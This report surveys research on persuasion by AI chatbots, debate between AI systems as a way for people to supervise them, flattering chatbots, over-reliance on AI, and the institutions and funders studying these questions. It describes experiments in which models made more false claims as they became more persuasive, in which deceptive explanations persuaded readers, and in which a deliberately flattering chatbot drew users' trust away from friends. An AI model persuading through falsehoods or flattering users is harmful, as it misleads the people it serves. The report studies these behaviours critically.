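The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

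The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, more than any other technique, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Simply telling it to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points.

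An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as more right than wrong, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 with the version from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
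| Open models with and without a filter that picked the most persuasive reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models with and without training on persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| A Llama model told to invent information with one told to use facts | No clear change | −2.5 points |

The bottom row suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product and did not themselves persuade people. Models persuaded people by making many checkable claims, and a model that has to produce 25 facts about housing policy in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

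This seems to conflict with the headline experiment, in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A headline is true or false, so one invented fact can decide whether a reader believes it. A view on housing policy rests on many considerations, so a false claim may be no more persuasive than a true one.

The opinion changes do not measure how much people were misled, since people can change their opinions for good reasons. The changes may also be larger than a campaign could achieve. Participants were paid and chose to talk for nine minutes on average, but few voters may want to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long.

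Humans are no longer clearly better than AI at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The contest was in writing, which suits a system that can produce relevant facts almost instantly.

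### Can the same ability correct people?

If AI persuades mainly by presenting evidence, it should also be able to talk people out of false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) found that it can. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that other experiments have similarly reduced scepticism about vaccines and climate change.

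As that paper's title indicates, AI can persuade people of both true and false claims. Jones and colleagues likewise found chatbots about equally persuasive for right and wrong answers when participants got no feedback. True claims have some advantage when people can check them, but if nobody does, what people end up believing depends mostly on which side the AI argues for.

### Does it help to hear the other side?

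Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each can expose the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

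Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The gain from debate is less impressive than it first appears, because the debate group began below 50% and could have gained almost nine points by guessing at random. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI models, and the debates alone raised their accuracy from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Judging from the published percentages, the three groups together improved from about 48% to 59%, which is better than guessing but means that people still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

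The comparison with a single adviser also gives debate an advantage, because the adviser was wrong about half the time, while one side in a debate always argues for the truth. Someone who always believed the adviser would have scored about 50%. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, as a good chatbot might be, people could do much better by following it than they did after reading the debates.

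Debate may be more useful when the AI is less reliable than that, or when people begin with a firm belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. Debate most helped people who already held mainstream views, who presumably needed correcting least. Earlier results were mixed. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, and others in which debate helped because the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Bansal and colleagues found that showing people arguments for two different answers did not make them more accurate, though the two sides could not reply to each other.

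### Months of use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used a chatbot that the researchers had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. Those participants had had one or two conversations, so the result does not show what would happen if the same chatbot argued for the same party every week. People might become harder to persuade as they learned how it argued, or they might come to trust it.

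In a longer study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm.

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The flattery did not measurably reduce their intellectual humility or make them rate themselves further above the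 average person.

These effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether they would grow or level off over months or years. Unlike many commercial chatbots, theirs also kept no memory of past conversations. Such memory could make a chatbot seem more understanding and give it more material for flattery.

Friends may limit the damage by disagreeing with a user the chatbot has encouraged, but only if the user still asks them. Experiments that assign chatbots at random also miss the effect of people choosing their own. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. In ordinary use, the people who hear the most flattery may therefore be those who like it most, and these experiments cannot show how it affects them over several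 years.

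## Which institutions have studied this jointly, and what came of it?

A study of how years of AI use change people would need psychologists to measure trust and skill, organisation scholars to follow people at work, and computer scientists to record the system's output. Several universities, companies and governments have tried to bring these fields together. In joint research, people from at least two of the fields design and publish a study together. Sharing a building or a grant is not enough, because people can do so for years and still publish separately.

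### A university centre

Thomas Malone, a professor at MIT's business school, directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, which brings together staff from that school, the Media Lab, the computer science laboratory and the department of brain and cognitive sciences. Among other things, the centre studies how people and machines could be more intelligent together than either alone, which is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. The centre notes that AI researchers traditionally considered it cheating to let people help a program while it was running.

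Malone's CV (MIT Sloan, 2023) lists the centre from 2006 onwards. The centre's funders have included the US National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office, and companies such as Cisco, Deloitte, Takeda and Toyota.

The centre's main contribution to research on reliance is the 2024 meta-analysis, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. It combined experiments from several fields, but two of its three authors were professors at the business school, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). It is therefore more an example of one team collecting results from many fields than of those fields working together. Vaccaro and colleagues made their data public, so a team in Berlin could later reanalyse them.

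Reliance is only one of the centre's interests. In an earlier project, Trust CoLab, more than 100 experts wrote scenarios about how trust in medicine might change by 2040. The centre also worked with the Toyota Research Institute on DesignAID, a tool that turns designers' text prompts into images. The centre is still active and recently studied whether AI negotiators do better when they are warm or aggressive.

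### A company programme

In May 2024, Microsoft published a page for its *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative*, which aims to help people avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a former professor of user experience design, leads the initiative. The page lists 68 other researchers and practitioners from across the company.

*Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk by Vorvoreanu (2024) about the team's work on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, described three internal findings. Most people, including advanced users, think of generative AI as a kind of web search. They are not inclined to check what it tells them. Those who do want to check often find it difficult.

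Vorvoreanu also criticised two common design choices. The first is a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, which she called the "warning sticker strategy". People seem to have learned that answers might be incorrect, but the notice does not mention that they might also be incomplete. Someone who asks for a medicine's side effects could check every effect listed and still not notice that one is missing. The second is citing sources in the style of a research paper, which she suggested can make an answer look so rigorous that people see no need to open the sources.

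These findings fit the experiments on Theta and on health misinformation, but the talk included no sample sizes or methods, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

The initiative's published work includes literature reviews and practical guidance. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams questions about how over-reliance might arise in their product, then ways to reduce it. The version on Microsoft's site for developers lists low AI literacy as a risk factor. That may be too simple, since Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance among people with moderate knowledge of AI.

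*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with users. This is useful for product teams that might otherwise add explanations to every answer and assume the problem is solved.

In October 2025, Microsoft set up a broader project, *Psychological influences of AI*, which covers trust, dependency, attention and well-being. Vorvoreanu is a member, and Microsoft now lists the over-reliance framework among the project's publications. The company's research seems to have moved from whether people accept wrong answers to how AI affects them more generally.

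The initiative is joint in that researchers and product designers work on the same problem, but much of what they have published together is guidance, which does not show whether Copilot's users now rely on it more appropriately.

### Teams formed for one paper

The clearest example of joint research is the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which suggested that explanations help mainly when people also get feedback. Its 12 authors include researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin and computer scientists at Humboldt University. Six of them, from all three institutions, classified the experiments in the MIT data by features such as feedback and practice. Two people assessed each study independently, and Berger settled their disagreements.

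This division of work matters because a psychologist and a computer scientist may disagree about whether an experiment gave people a real chance to learn. If each had classified the studies from their own field, differences in their judgement could have looked like differences between the fields. The European Union and the German Research Foundation funded the work, and the team declared no competing interests.

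A larger team wrote the position paper that supplied the common definition of over-reliance. The later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), has 17 authors from 12 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Apple. The collaboration produced an argument rather than an experiment, though the later version includes some new data.

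Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and used three language models to classify whether each involved over-reliance. They counted an incident only if all three classified it that way. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, and over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of all reported incidents. Some of the rise may reflect greater use of AI and more reports about it.

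The team also used two definitions of over-reliance. In the main text, it meant accepting wrong output or delegating when one should not, but for the incidents it meant relying on AI without adequate checking or supervision. Accepting a correct answer without checking it counts as over-reliance only under the second definition. This difference probably mattered little in a database of things that went wrong, but it would matter a great deal in a survey of ordinary use.

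Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models consists mostly of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure it, and argue against waiting for more cases because harms such as lost skills take years to appear. Their argument is a good reason to develop better measures, but it doesn't show that the harm is common, since a rare harm could also go unmeasured.

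### Publicly funded institutes

Governments have also paid for institutes that combine technical and social research on AI. Three of them list trust among their main concerns.

| | Founded | Public funding | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM), led by Carnegie Mellon University | May 2023 | $20 million over five years | AI and the social sciences |
| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland | May 2023 | $20 million | Computer science, engineering, law, public policy and the social sciences |
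| Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust), run by three universities in Germany's Ruhr region | 2021 | A share of €48 million a year | Data science, computer security and the social sciences |

Of the three, AI-SDM has the most relevant publication. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*, the NSF founded it to improve decisions in areas such as disaster management and public health. In February 2026, its co-director Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist, and seven co-authors published a framework for human-AI teams. The co-authors include Aarti Singh, the machine learning researcher who directs the institute, and Anita Woolley, the organisation scholar who reviewed research on trust with Ella Glikson. Another, Daniel Goldstein, works at Microsoft and is listed as part of its reliance initiative.

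Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and ask what people and AI can each contribute. For memory, an AI could keep track of which colleague knows about what, so that a hospital team facing a rare infection could quickly find the one doctor who has treated it. For attention, an AI could do the routine monitoring while people concentrate on ambiguous cases. This would relieve people of the task Bainbridge thought they did worst, but they would still have to notice when the AI's monitoring failed. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed alerts can cause complacency.

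For reasoning, the paper recommends that AI point out hidden assumptions and inconsistencies, and that people approve all consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility. This is a reasonable argument about accountability, but it does not show that human approval makes decisions more accurate. The paper combines ideas from several fields but reports no new experiment, so we do not know whether following its advice would improve a team's performance.

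TRAILS is a consortium of four universities funded by the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. In its fourth round of small grants, TRAILS gave just over $515,000 to five teams. One team plans to analyse how people express confidence and doubt about AI in their own words, which could avoid some of the problems with trust questionnaires. For example, a patient's comment that "it's usually right about doses" gives researchers more information than a rating of five out of seven.

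Another team, led by an engineer at George Washington University and a researcher at Cornell, will study why people react differently to the same AI failure. They will test whether explanations that fit people's values rebuild trust better than technical details do. If so, companies could use the method to restore trust in a system they have not fixed, so it would help to measure whether people also get better at recognising the system's mistakes. These projects are still plans, and their funding is meant to produce preliminary results that can attract larger grants.

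A joint centre can take years to build. The universities founded RC Trust in 2021 but presented it to the public only in November 2025. By then, it had filled 12 research professorships and one junior professorship, and had 32 doctoral researchers (RC Trust, 2025). The centre belongs to a wider alliance with three other research centres and a college. The state government spent about €75 million setting up the alliance between 2022 and 2024, and now funds it permanently.

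The social psychologist Nicole Krämer directs the centre. Its staff work in different cities but hold regular joint meetings and share a graduate school, according to RC Trust. The centre has also added a research group on human factors in AI systems. These arrangements are preparations for research on reliance rather than results, but they make joint studies more likely, since a doctoral student who has trained with both psychologists and computer scientists can design an experiment that satisfies both.

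### Why joint research is difficult

One obstacle is that researchers use the same words for different things. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists several published definitions of reliance, some based on the accuracy of people's decisions and others on how often people follow advice. The paper treats "automation bias" and "overreliance" as synonyms, but under the usual psychological definition, automation bias is a tendency that can cause over-reliance. A psychologist and a computer scientist could therefore agree to study "automation bias" and discover only later that one wanted to explain over-reliance while the other wanted to measure it.

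At a workshop that AI-SDM held in 2025, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argued that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance lack a statistical foundation, according to Carnegie Mellon University. If she is right, agreeing on one of these definitions would make experiments easier to compare but no better. The MIT meta-analysis largely avoided the problem by measuring performance rather than reliance. Researchers in every field can agree on how many diagnoses were correct, but this number does not show whether the wrong ones came from following the AI too often or too rarely.

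The fields also publish differently. Computer scientists present much of their work at annual conferences with fixed deadlines. The bibliography of Raees and Papangelis, for example, includes papers on AI advice from the 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings of one conference on user interfaces. Psychologists and organisation scholars usually get more credit for journal articles, which can take years to review. A young psychologist who spends a year on a conference paper may find that employers in her field give it little weight, while her colleague in computer science may not be able to wait for a journal.

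Researchers may then miss each other's work. Berger and colleagues recommend that future meta-analyses use broader search terms and include studies from before 2018, to cover more research on human factors and on judgement and decision making. Long before chatbots were widely used, these fields studied pilots who trusted their autopilots and people who ignored good advice.

Long delays are a particular problem because AI systems change so quickly. The MIT meta-analysis appeared in October 2024 but covered experiments published up to June 2023. Vaccaro was still presenting it in February 2026, at MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026). The experiment with BCG consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, but the article was published in 2026. A manager who reads either paper to decide how to use a current model is reading about how people worked with models her company has probably replaced.

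Joint teams that take years to publish would do better to test explanations of why people skip checks than to measure how often people follow a particular chatbot. Such measurements become outdated with the next model, but an explanation may hold for many models. For example, if people stop checking because checks rarely find anything, skipping should become more common as AI improves, and researchers can test that prediction on each new system.

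The last obstacle is access to data. Ibrahim and colleagues want to follow reliance through whole conversations, which requires transcripts and records of what users did with each answer. AI companies have this data for millions of people, while university researchers usually have to recruit their own participants. Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people with a browser extension, and Yazan and colleagues recorded 199 the same way. An OpenAI employee helped write the position paper, but the incidents it analysed came from a public database, not ChatGPT's records.

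Companies have good reasons not to share conversations, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. But university researchers often don't share their data either, even when it contains nothing so sensitive. Berger and colleagues note a lack of public datasets. They had data on every trial for only three studies, so they could examine how people learned during an experiment only in those three.

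### Company money

Microsoft can change Copilot's warning for some of its users and see whether they check more answers, while a university team would have to build an imitation and pay people to use it for an hour. Companies also know which problems their users have, and their researchers can talk directly to the designers who could fix them. Google DeepMind's experiment on checking its Gemini models' sentences is an example of what a company can do with its own system.

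Company researchers sometimes publish findings that are awkward for their employers. Vorvoreanu said publicly that people rarely check AI output and that a popular type of warning is only partly useful. The Decoder's *GenAI turns knowledge workers from problem solvers to AI output verifiers* describes a survey of 319 workers by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. The survey raised the possibility that heavy reliance on AI weakens critical thinking, but it relied on workers' own accounts, so it cannot show that their thinking got worse.

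Microsoft also publishes evidence that its products work. ITPro reports a Microsoft study in which Copilot users saved three hours a week on email. Both findings could be true, since people can save time by skipping checks. Researchers would have to measure time and errors in the same study to find out whether Copilot users did this.

Microsoft's interests could affect which remedies it favours. The initiative's page lists poor joint performance by people and AI, and "product abandonment", as the two harms of poor reliance. Microsoft has a stronger commercial reason to correct under-reliance than over-reliance, because users who under-rely on Copilot may cancel their subscriptions, while those who over-rely on it may keep paying for years without noticing the errors. It also has a reason to prefer remedies that people like, but Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to handle the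 AI's errors best with the designs they liked least.

Funding can also influence which questions university researchers ask. In its *AI and the New Future of Work CFP* (2026), Microsoft invited academics to apply for gifts of about $50,000 to $75,000. Applicants had four weeks to submit up to 500 words, and Microsoft promised decisions about two weeks after the deadline. Most public funders take much longer, and speed is valuable when models change every few months. But Microsoft's staff choose the winners and give applicants no feedback.

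The company has used these gifts to support research on over-reliance. In 2024, it funded Harmanpreet Kaur at the University of Minnesota to test whether a deliberately provocative assistant could stop people accepting or rejecting answers too quickly. But the 2026 call listed 12 suggested topics about AI and teamwork, and none mentioned over-reliance. Applicants could propose other topics, but a researcher who needs the money has good reason to choose one from the list. The resulting bias would be hard to see in any single paper, because every paper could be honest even if the field neglected a question.

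Sponsors may also learn about results before other people do. On an older version of its home page, the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence offered its partners faster access to findings and early versions of publications. This could give a company time to prepare a response to an unwelcome paper, though it does not give the company the right to change it.

Many projects have several funders. One example is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how trust leads to inappropriate reliance. Its first author, Tejas Srinivasan, had a fellowship funded by Amazon and a grant from a centre that the bank Capital One supports. The US defence research agency DARPA also helped fund the work. Having several funders makes researchers less dependent on any one of them, but all three of these may want people to use AI systems.

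Public funders have interests as well. When RC Trust opened, the head of its state government said that public acceptance was crucial to making the region a leader in digital technology. The University of Maryland (2023) announced that TRAILS would develop AI designed to "promote trust and mitigate risks". For someone who already trusts a chatbot too much, promoting trust would increase the risk. An institute that reports rising public trust as a success should also have to show that people have become better at spotting AI errors.

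Knowing who paid for a study helps readers see what to look out for, but they need its data and code to check it. Chandna and colleagues were able to examine earlier researchers' code, and discovered that those researchers had cut their stories to a tenth of their length. Nobody outside Microsoft can check the company's internal findings about Copilot in this way unless it releases the studies behind them.
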